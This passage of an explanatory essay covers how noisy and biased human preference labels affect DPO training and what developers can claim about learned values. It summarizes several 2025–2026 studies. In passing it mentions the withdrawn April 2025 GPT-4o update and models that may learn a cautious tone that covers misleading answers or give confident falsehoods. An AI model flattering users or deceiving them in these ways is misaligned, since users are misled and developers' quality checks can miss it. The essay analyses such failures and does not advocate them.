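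In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reduce or reverse the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts. Their model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained without the flips. The method can't identify every flipped label. Luo et al. prove that even someone who knew the true score gap d and assumed a 50% chance of a flip would misjudge a single label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 23% for a gap of 1.2.

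In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated biased labels instead of random flips. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 labelers who on average added about 1.0 to the score of answers with a favoured kind of name. A labeler who adds 1.0 picks the favoured signature 73% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The starting model used both kinds of name equally often, but after ordinary DPO it gave the favoured kind a probability of 0.96. Averaging over the labelers did not remove the bias, and optimization amplified it.

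Their remedy gives each labeler a bias parameter for a feature the developer names in advance. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift. On MultiPref, which has human labelers, it removed about half of the increase in length that DPO caused. But the labels determine only how the labelers' biases differ from one another, not the overall level of bias. To fix that level, the method either keeps the starting model's rate of using the feature or moves the rate to a target the developer chooses.

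### Whether success in practice answers the worry

Preference training improves models even with badly corrupted labels, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how much any error can change the model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found similar tolerance when the reward came from automatic tests of code. Performance stayed close to the noise-free result at low to moderate noise and dropped substantially only at 40% and above. This is strong evidence that developers don't need to pay for near-perfect labels when the mistakes are scattered.

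A trained model's success is weaker evidence about shared bias, because success is often judged by another set of preferences, which can carry the same bias. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, correcting the planted bias caused no loss in judged quality, so a developer who checked only quality would have had little reason to prefer the corrected model. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update of April 2025 even though it had done well in a test with users. Good reward-model accuracy doesn't guarantee a good trained model either. Raj cites a study of personalized preferences in which reward-model accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 with the trained model's accuracy.

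A developer can directly test how label error affects the model's behaviour by retraining with labels from different people, or by planting a known bias in a small share of the labels and retraining. The first test measures the variation between labeler pools, and the second measures how strongly the pipeline amplifies a bias of known size.

### What a developer can claim about learned values

The evidence a claim needs depends on how far the claim goes beyond the labels.

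| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These labelers preferred answers with feature X | A comparison that varies X, with an uncertainty budget |
| The reward model predicts what such people prefer | Tests with new people and with answers from the trained model |
| Training made the model show X more often | Its behaviour before and after, over several training runs with different labelers |
| The model pursues X for its own sake | Its behaviour where X no longer earns approval |

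Choices between answers are not enough to support claims about how much weight a model gives one thing over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always find the best model from such choices alone. For example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer with a spelling mistake removed, and about as many will prefer one with dangerous medical advice removed, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements equal weight. If training can either fix the spelling on two prompts or remove dangerous advice on one, the reward fitted to these choices will be higher for fixing the spelling.

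Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for each improvement, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took the labelers roughly 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. The test favours the model trained on payments, because both models had to predict payments, but it shows that choices left out information about how strong the preferences were.

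A well-stated claim, with invented numbers, might read: "We trained model B on 50,000 labels from 80 UK contractors. It now expresses uncertainty in 62% of its answers to 1,000 new medical questions, up from 41%. Three more runs, each with different contractors, gave 57% to 66%. Doctors found more errors in the answers that expressed uncertainty than in the others. We haven't tested users who press for a definite answer."

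The developer can't conclude from 50,000 human judgments that model B has learned to value honesty. The labels came from only 80 contractors, so they provide less evidence than 50,000 independent judgments would. The contractors may have rewarded a cautious tone, which often accompanies honesty but can also appear in a misleading answer. The developer also hasn't checked what model B does when a user would clearly prefer a confident falsehood.
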